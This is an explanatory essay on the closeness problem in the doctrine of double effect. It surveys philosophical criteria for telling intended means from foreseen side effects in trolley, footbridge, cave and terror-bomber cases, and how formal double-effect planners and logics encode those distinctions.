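# The closeness problem and how formal double-effect systems decide which effects are intended

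## Double effect, two trolley cases and the parts of a formal system

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Defenders hold that the first raid may be permissible but the second is not, even if the number and certainty of deaths are the same.

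Applying the doctrine of double effect therefore requires telling a means from a side effect, which is hard when the harm is very close to what the agent wants. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Computer scientists have faced it too since the mid-2010s, when several of them began building formal double-effect systems, which are logics, planners or programs that take a description of a case and return whether an action satisfies the doctrine. To build one, a programmer has to write down the distinction between means and side effect that a theologian can leave to good judgment.

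### The four conditions

Accounts of double effect usually start with Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence so long as he intends only to save his own life. Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. Scholars still dispute what he meant by "intend". The modern doctrine is in his text if the word covers a person's means as well as their ultimate end. If it covers only the ultimate end, the doctrine is absent, because Aquinas then let the defender kill as a means to safety. Mangan's 1949 article *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* defended the reading that includes means.

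The same article has a formulation of the doctrine that later writers often use. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect, provided that four conditions hold together:

1. The nature of the act: the action in itself is "good or at least indifferent".
2. Right intention: the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. Means: the good effect does not come about "by means of the evil effect".
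4. Proportionality: the agent has "a proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

Right intention and the means condition overlap. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, explained that in the strict sense people intend both their ends and the means they choose, including means they regret. Anyone who knowingly uses a harm as a means therefore breaks both conditions. But right intention concerns what the agent has in mind, whereas the means condition concerns how one effect produces another. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the good effect to flow from the action at least as immediately as the bad effect does. Someone who acts out of hatred for the victim can meet this requirement and still have a bad intention. The distinction matters in software because formal systems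 usually check the two conditions with different mechanisms.

Most writers take proportionality to mean weighing the size of the harm against that of the benefit. Some add that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives, and Michael Walzer, writing about war, asked agents to accept extra risk themselves to reduce the harm. Writers also disagree about how strict the ban on harmful means is. In traditional Catholic applications, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. A secular version may require only a weightier justification for harming as a means than for harming as a side effect.

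Mangan did not think of the principle as "an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and he remarked that moralists often reach opposite conclusions when they apply it to identical cases. They agreed on the substance of the four conditions, so the disagreement must have come from applying them, perhaps from how they weighed the effects or how they described the case. A formal system fixes the procedure for weighing the effects, but people can still describe the same case differently.

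### The switch and the footbridge

Two imaginary cases have become the standard tests. The first goes back to Foot, who described the driver of a runaway tram. The driver can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander. In this switch case, a trolley is running towards five people, and the bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, which Thomson called "Fat Man", the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. If the bystander pushes him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and the five will live. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, and she reported that everybody she had asked about the push said it would be wrong.

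On the usual reading, the four conditions give this pair of answers. In the switch case, turning a trolley onto another track is not wrong in itself. The bystander intends to save the five and has no wish to hurt the one. The five survive because the trolley has left their track, and they would survive even if the side track were empty, so the one person's death is not a means of saving them. Saving five lives at the loss of one is a grave enough reason, so the action meets all four conditions.

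The push also kills one person and saves five, and the final aim is the same. But here the five survive because the trolley runs into the man. On the usual reading, his death is a means to the rescue, so the push fails the means condition.

The doctrine may also rule out the push for a simpler reason, the nature of the act. Thomson held that shoving someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm, and a defender of the doctrine could say something similar. But in another version, the man is leaning on a low handrail and the bystander only has to wobble it. Wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody if nothing comes of it, yet Thomson thought that making the man fall this way was no more permissible than shoving him. If she is right, a defender who relies on the wrongness of shoving will have trouble explaining the handrail case and will have to rely on the means condition instead.

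Some philosophers dispute that double effect explains these judgments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them into two groups. Some deny that the bystander may throw the switch at all; Thomson herself adopted this view in 2008, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that an absolutist version of the doctrine does not permit it. Others, such as Alison McIntyre, deny that the doctrine could account for the permission even if there is one. John Mikhail, however, takes the contrast between the two cases as evidence that people judge by an implicit principle of this kind. Builders of formal systems have mostly tried to capture the usual reading, so it is the natural place to begin, whatever its merits as ethics.

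In 1985 Thomson also proposed a test for whether an agent uses one person to save five. If the agent could still have saved the five had the one gone out of existence just before he began, he was not using the one. Otherwise, he may have been. A surgeon who cuts up a healthy man for his organs needs the man to save the five, while the bystander at the switch does not need the workman on the side track.

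Thomson thought the check too simple, however, because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the man on it stops the trolley. She believed that the bystander may still turn the trolley in this case, even though he needs the man to be there. She went on to explain the cases by appeal to rights. Programmers have since built something very like the check she discarded.

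### What a formal system needs

Before a program can apply the four conditions to a case, a modeller must describe the case by supplying a vocabulary of facts or events, causal rules, a statement of what the agent intends and moral value labels. An encoding is this complete description in the form that the system accepts. The system's designer must supply a means test, which is a procedure for deciding whether one effect is a means to another. Encoding formats differ between systems. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), for example, uses encodings called causal agency models.

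A formal system can reason only about what its vocabulary can express. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describe the world with fluents, which are conditions that can hold at one moment and not at another. For example, *dead(P)* begins to hold when the trolley hits workman P. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, instead use state variables, each of which always has exactly one value from a fixed list. In their switch case, the variable *tram* can have the value start, left or right. They call a variable paired with one of its values, such as *tram = left*, a fact.

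With either vocabulary, the modeller has to choose a grain, meaning how finely to divide what happens. Being hit by a trolley and dying of it could be encoded as one fact or two, and the four conditions don't determine which is right.

Causal rules connect the facts. In a planning model they take the form of actions with effects. The bystander's action *pull* moves the lever, and a timed event called *advance* then carries the trolley down whichever track the lever selects and, one step later, kills whoever is there. Other modellers write structural equations. A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that immediately influence it. For the switch case, let *Switch* be 1 if the bystander throws the switch and 0 if not. Two equations are then enough:

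*FiveDie = 1 − Switch*

*OneDies = Switch*

Such equations are causal, and not merely arithmetical, because of how they behave under an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its normal causes and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the bystander throws the switch, so that *Switch* is 1, and an intervention then sets *OneDies* to 0. The trolley goes down the side track, but the workman lives. Because the equation for *FiveDie* does not include *OneDies*, *FiveDie* stays at 0, and the five survive whether or not the workman dies.

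The choice of variables affects the causal claims. In the two equations above, throwing the switch is a direct cause of the workman's death. If a variable for the trolley's position is added between them, it becomes an indirect cause, though the events are the same. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that two closely related models can even give different answers about whether one event causes another at all. They regard this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model represents the world better. That seems fair for causation in general, but for double effect it means that two people can agree on the doctrine, run the same program and still get different verdicts because they modelled the case differently.

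The system also needs a specification of what the agent intends. In a planner, the goal provides this; in both of the trolley models by Lindner and colleagues, the goal is that the five are alive, and nothing else. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use an intention operator, a logical symbol for "agent *a* intends at time *t* that such-and-such". They insist that intentions cannot be inferred from what the agent values. Most people value a million dollars without intending to win it, because they know it is out of reach. Outward behaviour is not enough to identify intentions either. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a human, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so where possible. On their account, only that car's action violates the doctrine. A checker therefore needs access to the intentions and prohibitions of the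 machine it checks.

Possible-worlds models give another reason to treat intention as a separate input. Logicians commonly use these models for knowledge and belief, but extending them to intention commits logicians to closure principles, under which an agent who intends one thing also intends other things that follow from it or are equivalent to it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) rejects such principles for intention, even as idealisations. An agent can intend one thing, know that it is equivalent to a second, and not intend the second. For example, the bystander at the switch intends the trolley to go down the side track and knows that, in this situation, it will go there if and only if the workman dies, but he does not intend the death. A logic that extended intention across that equivalence would count the death as intended and could not distinguish side effects from intended effects.

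Moral value labels mark which items are good, neutral or bad. Lindner and colleagues attach a number to every action and every fact, and count anything below zero as morally bad. Pulling the lever scores 0 and pushing the man −1. One death scores −1, the deaths of the five −5 and their survival 5. The system uses the labels on actions to test the first of Mangan's conditions. It uses the labels on facts to identify which effects to examine as possible bad means, and to calculate the sum for proportionality. Their version of proportionality requires only that this sum be above zero, and after the lever is pulled it is 5 − 1 = 4. The modeller chooses the numbers, and the planner does not check whether they are right or whether the label on an action fits the labels on its effects.

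The remaining condition is the means test. Most versions derive from the but-for test, which counts X as a cause of Y if Y would not have held had X not held. The bystander's throwing the switch passes as a cause of the rescue, because the five would have died if he had not thrown it. The workman's death does not pass, as the intervention on *OneDies* showed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple analysis of this kind. One well-known problem is backup causes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a room lit by both an electric lamp and a candle. A person could still see if either one were removed, so under the but-for test neither seems to be what makes the room visible.

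A designer who adopts a but-for test must also decide whether to imagine the case without the victim's death, without some larger fact that includes the death, or without the victim himself, as in Thomson's check. The choice hardly matters in the switch case, because the five live in all three versions.

In the footbridge case, the pusher needs something heavy on the track, but he doesn't need the man to die. If the man stopped the trolley and survived with a few bruises, the plan would still have worked. Foot recognized the general difficulty in 1967. Yet Lindner and colleagues' planner and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic both classify the push as using a harm as a means. Which part of each system makes the death a means: the facts, the causal rules, the stated intention, the value labels or the means test?

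## Foot's closeness objection and the relations proposed to answer it

Foot came to the problem through abortion. Catholic moralists who relied on the doctrine of double effect allowed a surgeon to remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman, although the fetus would die. They did not allow him to perform a craniotomy, in which he crushes a child's skull during labour to save the mother, because they held that he intends the child's death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the death is not strictly a means to saving her. The surgeon needs to make the skull smaller, and the operation would work just as well if the child survived it. The death therefore looks like a foreseen side effect by the doctrine's own definitions.

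Foot thought this a reasonable reading of the doctrine's wording, but one that would "make nonsense of it from the beginning". She illustrated its oddity with a story philosophers already knew. A party of potholers is leaving a cave when the fat man in front gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising, and the others have a stick of dynamite. In one version, his head is inside the cave and he will drown with them if they do nothing. In another, rescuers will free him in due course. Suppose the others blow him up and then say that they foresaw his death but wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot believed that anyone who uses the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line.

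Foot gave two reasons for rejecting Hart's treatment of the craniotomy. First, the crushing of the skull and the death may be one event. The surgeon would want that event under one description and regret it under another, but could not aim at only part of it. Second, even if there are two events, they are "much too close" for the doctrine to separate. Foot asked what the criterion of closeness is but set the question aside. She confined the rest of her argument to cases that she took to be clear on any reasonable definition, and in the end she preferred to explain them by the difference between injuring people and failing to help them.

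### The footbridge and the terror bomber

Foot's paper does not include the footbridge case. Thomson introduced it in 1976, comparing George, who shoves the fat man, with a surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient (quoted in study questions from MIT OpenCourseWare). Other philosophers later applied Foot's question to the case. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, observed that the pusher's plan must include the man's body absorbing the trolley's energy, which causes his death but is not the same thing as his death. Ralph Wedgwood made a similar point in 2011. In a passage quoted by Black (2019), he argues that the pusher could "legitimately claim not to intend the man's death", because if the man survived by a miracle, the pusher would not need to do anything more to him.

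Foot's own account of aiming at a death supports Wedgwood here. She compared the tram driver with a judge who has an innocent man executed to calm a mob. If the workman on the narrow track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not jump down and brain him with a crowbar, whereas the judge would have to kill the innocent man some other way if he proved hard to hang. The pusher, like the driver, would not go on to kill a victim who survived.

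Jonathan Bennett, who wanted to keep the concept of intending something as a means out of basic moral thinking, pressed the objection furthest. In 1981 he suggested finding out what an agent intends by imagining the agent with different beliefs. Two bombers usually illustrate the doctrine, a terror bomber and a pilot with a military target, in this case a factory. The test is to suppose that each had believed nobody would die, and to adjust his other beliefs only where they concern what the deaths would have brought about. The terror bomber would then cancel the raid because he would expect morale to hold, while the other pilot would still fly because he would still expect to destroy the factory. This is a but-for test applied to beliefs, and like an intervention in a causal model, it leaves everything upstream of the change alone.

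Bennett's test supports the doctrine up to this point, but it also implies that the terror bomber does not intend the civilians' deaths. He needs their bodies to lie still only until the enemy has taken them for dead and given up, and he would have bombed them just the same if he had believed that they would get up again after the war. Bennett thought this result absurd and blamed the concept of an intended means. Banning all such fine distinctions would not help, because some of them are harmless. A politician who breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December may know that the union will never recover, but it still seems right to say that he intended only to leave it in disorder for a month.

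Defenders of the doctrine reply, as Fitzpatrick (2006) did in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, that this bomber meant to make the civilians look dead by killing them, so he has mistaken an earlier step in his own plan for a side effect. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, added that the bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs but did not. He would have been content with a miracle, but that proves only that the deaths were not his ultimate end.

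This is a good answer, but its scope is limited. Fitzpatrick himself pointed out that the bomber can redescribe the earlier step by saying he meant to hit people with bombs hard enough to make them look dead, but did not mean to kill them. Delaney discusses a case by Mark Johnston in which the killing is not part of the causal chain at all. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The attackers set off the weapons over inhabited places. The explosions cause the surrender, and the deaths contribute nothing to it. The cave and footbridge cases have the same structure. The explorers do not blow the man up by killing him, and the pusher does not stop the trolley by killing him.

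To do what its defenders want, a criterion of closeness has to count the death as intended in the cave, in the bomber's redescribed plan and on the footbridge, but not in the switch case. The candidates give these results:

| Relation between the intended means and the death | Cave | Terror bomber | Footbridge | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They belong to one act, on a coarse count | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
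| They are one event, on a fine count | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| The means logically entails the death | Arguable | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| The means makes the death virtually certain | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| The means constitutes the death | Intended | Intended | Depends on how he dies | Not intended |

### Identity of events

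The bystander at the switch moves his hand, throws the switch, diverts the trolley and kills the workman. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that a person in such a case performs one action with several descriptions. On their view, blowing up the man in the cave is killing him, and pushing the man off the bridge is killing him. This may seem to imply that anyone who intends the blowing up or the pushing also intends the killing.

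Bennett had two objections to this. First, throwing the switch is also killing the workman, so the argument would condemn the bystander along with the explorers. Second, as Anscombe had already argued, an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may pull a trigger on purpose and kill his wife without meaning to, even though his pulling the trigger was his killing her. Foot's suggestion about one event therefore does little to show that the explorers intended the death. They can agree that they performed a single act and say that it was intentional only as a way of clearing the exit.

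Anscombe would not have accepted the plea. In a passage that Fitzpatrick quotes, she wrote that the circumstances and the immediate facts about someone's means "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". This seems right, and it rules out the idea that people can choose their intentions by privately directing their attention. But it does not explain which facts require which descriptions, which is what Foot had asked.

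Other philosophers count events more finely. Jaegwon Kim took an event to be an object's having a property at a time, so that different properties make different events. Alvin Goldman divided acts in a similar way and studied how people do one act by doing another. John Mikhail later used Goldman's scheme to model moral judgment. On these theories, the man's flying apart and his dying are two events even if they happen at the same instant, and so are the collision on the track and the death. Under an identity criterion, neither death would then count as intended. Pruss notes that if events are divided finely enough, even an ordinary terror bomber could claim to intend only "the deaths of the civilians as a means to ending the war", which is not synonymous with "the deaths of the civilians".

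Pruss's own proposal keeps the coarse way of counting but applies it to outcomes, and it no longer relies on intention alone. He imagines an always truthful magnate who will donate enough to save a million lives if an agent goes into a zoo at night and shoots the first mammal he sees. The agent knows that this mammal is the zookeeper. His plan does not depend on the victim's being human, so on Pruss's account he does not intend to kill a human being. But an agent *accomplishes* whatever in the world fulfils part of his plan, under any description. The mammal's death is the human's death, so the agent accomplishes a human being's death. On Pruss's reformulated doctrine, an action is intrinsically wrong on account of a basic evil, meaning something bad in itself, if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil.

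Pruss also insists that an effect is always distinct from its cause, so the pilot who bombs the factory accomplishes the explosion but not the civilian deaths it causes. By the same reasoning, the pusher does not accomplish the man's death, and Pruss accepts this. He argues that the push is wrong because it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. The collision is itself such a danger, whereas a trolley's taking a particular track is dangerous only because somebody happens to be there. The consent condition explains why a soldier may throw himself on a grenade but may not throw a bystander on it.

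These are the usual verdicts, though the footbridge verdict now depends on a principle about endangering people. There is also some tension in how Pruss reaches that verdict. He lists decapitation among the causes of death that are bad in themselves, so being crushed presumably belongs on the list too. In that case, the pusher avoids violating the original prohibition only if the body's absorbing the trolley's energy is a different event from its being crushed. Pruss leaves the theory of how to count accomplishments for future work, so he has no settled answer on whether the two events are different.

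### Logical necessity and causal certainty

Perhaps a harm is too close to the intended means when the means could not possibly occur without it. If "could not possibly" refers to logic or the meanings of words, the criterion covers very little. Fitzpatrick points out that even crushing a skull does not logically entail injury or death, since the inference also requires facts about bodies. A defender might insist that a man in small pieces is dead by definition. The criterion would then cover the cave case, but people can look dead while alive, and the man on the track might survive the collision.

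Entailment also includes too much. Pruss points out that every report of anything he has done entails that 2 + 2 = 4, which he has never accomplished. Restricting the rule to relevant consequences does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent brings about the event that Sarah, knowing some fact, wishes for. This entails that the fact obtains, but the agent did not make it obtain. Pruss is writing about accomplishment, but *Hyperintensional Intention* rejects the corresponding closure principle for intention.

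The alternative criterion is natural necessity, on which an agent intends a harm if he knows that, given how the world works, his means is virtually certain to produce it. This criterion counts all three of the difficult deaths as intended, but it also counts the civilian deaths near the factory and the workman's death on the side track, which is just as certain in the usual version of the case. Fitzpatrick responds that certainty only makes a harm more clearly foreseen, since an agent can be quite sure that something will happen without having any use for it.

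Hart's suggestion looks more discriminating. It makes closeness depend on whether acts of a given *kind* invariably go with harms of a given kind. Crushing skulls is always harmful, while turning trolleys usually hurts nobody. But the result depends on how one describes the kind of act. Turning a trolley onto a track whose occupants cannot escape is about as deadly as crushing a skull. Fitzpatrick rejects the suggestion because he thinks only the relation between means and harm in the individual case matters.

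Some philosophers do give certainty a role. According to Fitzpatrick, Anscombe applied the distinction between intended and foreseen harm only to harm that is not inevitable, and Bennett conceded in 1995 that it might have a small moral role within the same limit. This position is consistent, but it means the doctrine no longer permits the bystander to throw the switch when the workman is certain to die, a consequence Anscombe accepted. It would also be of little use in a planner such as Lindner and colleagues', where the modeller specifies exactly what each action will do, so every effect is certain. Foot recognised the limits of appealing to uncertainty in 1967, when she wrote that real tram drivers can hope the man on the track will escape, but that some outcomes in medicine are so sure that it would be a quibble to call them probable.

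### Constitution

Fitzpatrick's own criterion, which lies between these extremes, is that a harm is too close to an intended means when the relation between the two states of affairs is "a constitutive one rather than a merely causal one". Diverting the trolley causes the workman's death, whereas in the cave, the man's being killed consists in the explosion of his body. Fitzpatrick compares this to archery, where nobody can aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target that the spot helps to make up.

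Fitzpatrick avoids Bennett's objection to the identity view because his criterion concerns states of affairs, not acts. He can agree that diverting the trolley and killing the workman are one act, since the trolley's being on the side track and the workman's being dead are still two states of affairs, and the first merely causes the second. The criterion also gives the verdicts on surgery that Foot's moralists wanted. Crushing the skull constitutes the child's serious injury or death, but removing the womb does not constitute the death of the fetus, because the removal and the dying are events in different things. The refined terror bomber also loses his excuse, since being struck by lethal bombs in such a way as to look dead is hardly separate from being killed.

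Timing also matters. Suppose a woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he may bleed to death for lack of medical help. If she cuts him on Monday and he dies on Tuesday, the cut and the death are distinct events, and she need not intend his death. Similarly, Bennett's politician need not intend the union's final collapse, because it is a further event that comes after the disruption he wanted. Fitzpatrick can therefore accept the politician's distinction between disruption and collapse while rejecting the bomber's distinction. Bennett had thought that nobody could do this on principle.

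Fitzpatrick does not discuss the footbridge push, but his examples show what his account implies about it. If the trolley crushes the man and he dies on the spot, the case resembles the cave, and the pusher intends the man's death. If the man stops the trolley and dies in hospital the next day, the case resembles the knife wound, and the pusher does not intend his death. Yet the pusher's plan, action and knowledge of the danger could be the same in both versions, so it is hard to believe that the time of death should change the doctrine's verdict.

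A defender could answer that the pusher intends a serious injury either way, and that this is bad enough for the means condition to forbid the push. This is probably the best reply available, but it gives up the claim that the *death* is a means, and it makes the verdict depend on how bad one considers the injury alone. Even in the version where the man dies at once, applying Fitzpatrick's criterion requires deciding how to classify the collision. Pruss classes the absorption of energy as a cause of death, while a follower of Fitzpatrick would presumably say that the crushing and the dying are the same thing. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about every physical detail.

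Fitzpatrick illustrates a different difficulty with a case in which a university takes financial aid away from any student with an F. Under this policy, having an F constitutes being ineligible. A teacher who knows and dislikes the policy gives a student the F he deserves. Fitzpatrick thinks one could accept that the teacher intends the loss of aid, but he prefers to limit his criterion to natural relations, because conventions depend on other people's agency and the teacher can distance himself from what they have decided. This explains why we might blame the administration, but it is less clear that it explains what the teacher intends. If intending one state of affairs were enough for intending another that it constitutes, it should not matter who set up the relation.

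Some cases are intermediate. Fitzpatrick counts the obliteration of a whole area as constituting the destruction of everyone in it, just as erasing a computer file constitutes erasing its text, so a pilot who flattens a village to kill one militant intends the other deaths too. He finds it harder to place an attack on a military bunker in which the enemy is holding civilians. There is also no obvious break in the series of cases between a man who dies in an explosion and one who bleeds to death over a day. Fitzpatrick offers no necessary and sufficient conditions because he thinks the subject does not allow any. He holds that a criterion is useful if it settles the clear cases, just as we can tell day from night despite dusk. That is a reasonable standard for a moral philosopher, but a program must also return a result in the unclear cases, and someone has to specify what that result is.

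### Closeness without a criterion

Delaney doubts that anyone will analyse closeness into something more precise, and he proposes to use it as it is. He suggests that when two effects are close enough, the corresponding intentions consolidate. Johnston's attackers might have one complex intention, to detonate the weapons and kill the civilians, or two intentions that no rational agent could hold separately. Either way, the doctrine applies to them even though the deaths do not help bring about the surrender. Delaney restricts this to what he calls felt closeness because he does not want to say that people intend every regrettable thing they have considered and accepted, which would make the pilot over the factory a terror bomber.

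He also considers and rejects a rule designed for the fortress case, under which an agent who does something to make people appear dead, foreseeing that it will kill them, counts as intending their deaths. He objects that this changes the concept of intention for the sake of one doctrine. He is wary of what he calls "backsolving", where a philosopher first decides which actions are permissible and then sorts their effects into intended and foreseen so that the doctrine yields those verdicts. Alison McIntyre had similarly warned that the distinction must not depend, directly or indirectly, on judgments of permissibility.

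Felt closeness may not pass McIntyre's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people were more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapproved of it. Its example is an agent who swerves a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many of us are inclined to say that he intended the workman's death, although the death is no more useful to him than to a bystander saving five people. If feelings about blame can produce that judgment, they can also produce a feeling that two effects are close. A philosopher who relies on such feelings to decide what the pusher intends may be working backward from a moral verdict without noticing.

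### The strict view

Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis, who developed what critics named the new natural law theory, do not look for a criterion of closeness because they deny that closeness matters. Moschella (2023) sets out and defends the strict view in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. On this view, an agent who chooses to act adopts a proposal made up of the end and whatever he takes to be necessary, in that plan, for reaching it. He intends only what the proposal contains, so effects that he foresees with certainty and that are causally inseparable from his means remain outside his intention.

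In Moschella's example, a soldier jumps on a grenade to save his comrades. He chooses to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel with his body. He will almost certainly die, but he does not choose his death, so he does not commit suicide. The strict view treats other people's deaths in the same way. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only defence against an attacker is a flame-thrower at close range, and notes that followers of Aquinas would allow that he may fire it intending only to incapacitate. Boyle, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on the point, found it hard to deny that the child's death in a craniotomy is a side effect. By the same standard, the explorers need not intend the fat man's death, and the pusher need not intend the death on the track. The terror bomber is guilty of intentional killing if he planned to make people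 look dead by killing them. If he really planned only to make them lie still, it is hard to see how a strict theorist could say that he intended to kill.

Strict theorists keep the concept of intention this narrow because their doctrine belongs to a theory with absolute prohibitions, including one against intentionally damaging a basic human good such as life. To many readers this will still seem to concede Foot's objection in full. But anyone who acts will damage some good as a side effect. Moschella mentions that by staying at home to write her paper, she may hurt friends who had invited her to dinner. Nobody could follow a rule against ever damaging a good, even as a side effect. An absolute rule has to apply to what people choose, because only that is fully under their control. Any relation that makes more effects count as intended also adds to what is never permissible, whatever is at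 stake. If the soldier's death were close enough to count as intended, strict theorists would have to condemn him.

Moschella also holds that what people choose shapes their character in a way that what they merely accept does not. Someone who intends a death, even with deep regret, has set his will on it and fails if it doesn't happen. This matches Foot's contrast between the judge and the tram driver fairly well. It also makes the strict view more consistent than its rivals, because the same concept of intention applies to heroes and villains and doesn't depend on a prior moral verdict.

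Strict theorists can still hold that the push is wrong, because they hold people responsible for foreseen side effects. Moschella lists other norms that an action can break, including a norm of fairness that prohibits arbitrarily putting the good of one person or group before that of another. A strict theorist could argue that the pusher treats the man on the bridge unfairly, but would then have to explain why the bystander at the switch does not treat the workman just as unfairly. The means condition was supposed to explain the difference, but on the strict account both agents foresee a death that neither intends. Anyone who accepted the doctrine because it seemed to explain the two trolley cases has therefore lost that reason for accepting it, though Grisez, Boyle and Finnis had other reasons.

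Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions in 2015 and concluded that they fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to their survey when it says that "no clear resolution of this problem has emerged". Joshua Stuchlik disagreed with them in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) and tried again to answer the objection in a book chapter, *The Closeness Problem* (2021). He explains that the objection has lasted because, if intentions are fine-grained, an agent need not intend harm in nearly every situation, so the doctrine seems to need a criterion of excessive closeness, which is extremely difficult to specify. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, a more recent survey in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, distinguishes several versions of the objection. It argues that the strongest may be a dilemma built from two of them, and that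 nobody has solved it. Warren Quinn had already proposed avoiding the difficulty by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that he foresees will harm them, instead of whether he intends the victim's death.

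## Forbidding intended involvement instead of intended death

The pusher on the footbridge can say that he intended only the collision and not the man's death. A criterion of closeness answers him by broadening the concept of intention to cover the death. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, left his claim unchallenged and changed what the doctrine forbids, from intended death to intended involvement.

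His version counts against what he called *direct agency*. An agent harms someone by direct agency if three things are true:

1. He deliberately involves that person in something.
2. He does so to further his purpose by way of the person's being involved.
3. The harm comes, at least in part, from that involvement.

Harmful agency is *indirect* if the agent intends nothing of this kind for the victims, or if what he intends for them does not contribute to their harm. The revised doctrine requires a stronger justification for harm by direct agency than for equal harm by indirect agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine does not ban direct agency absolutely, so a large enough benefit could justify either kind.

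The pusher intends to involve the man in a collision with the trolley. The collision saves the five, so the involvement serves the pusher's purpose. It also kills the man, so the harm comes from the involvement. None of these steps depends on whether the pusher intends the death, or on whether the collision and the death are one event. Even if the man dies in hospital the next day, his death still comes from the collision, so Quinn avoids the awkward result that the constitution criterion gave for a delayed death.

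An empty side track would serve the bystander at the switch just as well, so he intends nothing for the workman and his agency is indirect. Thomson's loop variant is harder for Quinn to handle. There the bystander needs the trolley to hit the man, so his agency is direct, but Thomson thought he may still turn the trolley. Quinn could reply that saving five lives is justification enough, but he would then have to explain why it is not enough on the footbridge.

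Others have also concluded that the constraint must reach beyond intended harm. Bronner and Goldstein (2018), in *A stronger doctrine of double effect*, describe harmful acts that seem to break the constraint although the agent does not intend the harm. Their theory of why intention matters yields the traditional constraint as a special case, along with several stronger demands. Simon Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, argues that a version of Quinn's distinction fits the evidence on ordinary moral judgments better than closeness or strict intention does. (He is not the Fitzpatrick who proposed the constitution criterion.)

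### Objections from errands, misses and bombs

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argued that Quinn's distinction sorts cases wrongly. In one of their examples, Jack wants to be alone in the library with Mary to ask her for a date, so he gets an acquaintance, Sam, to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack foresees that one of the drunk drivers racing nearby will kill Sam, and one does. Sam's departure serves Jack's purpose and leads to his death, so this is direct agency in Quinn's sense. But the death doesn't help Jack, and his motives seem to have the same structure as those of the pilot who bombs a factory near civilians.

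Quinn could exclude the case by requiring the harm to come from the same aspect of the involvement that is useful. Sam's absence from the library is useful to Jack, but the drive to the coffeehouse kills Sam. The terror bomber could then say that he needed the civilians only to seem dead, and that the harm came from the way he produced this appearance. So Quinn has to count Jack as a direct agent unless he accepts the requirement, which may prevent him from counting the bomber as one. An intermediate requirement would have to specify how closely the useful aspect and the harm must be connected, which is the closeness problem again.

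This is a serious objection, though a defender of Quinn might accept that Jack acts by direct agency. Jack has, after all, deceived a man into a deadly situation for his own convenience. Fischer and colleagues stress that they are classifying Jack's motives, not excusing him, but it is unclear whether his motives should be classed with the pilot's.

The opposite mistake arises when a malicious plan goes wrong. Bill hates Sam and drives to the coffeehouse car park to run him over in case the drunk drivers miss him. Bill's flashy car distracts Sam, who swerves onto a railway line, where a train kills him. What Bill intended for Sam never happened, so it did not contribute to the death, and on Quinn's definition Bill's agency is indirect. The definition gives the same result for a terror bomber who aims at a school and hits a hospital.

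In another pair of cases, there is a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. In the first, we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box that contains it. The bomb kills her once she has carried it clear of the books. In the second, we ask her to put the books in a protective steel case, expecting the bomb to kill her while she does it. She forgets the instructions and carries the bomb away instead, with the same result. Only the first case is direct agency, so Mary's mistake seems to make our conduct easier to justify.

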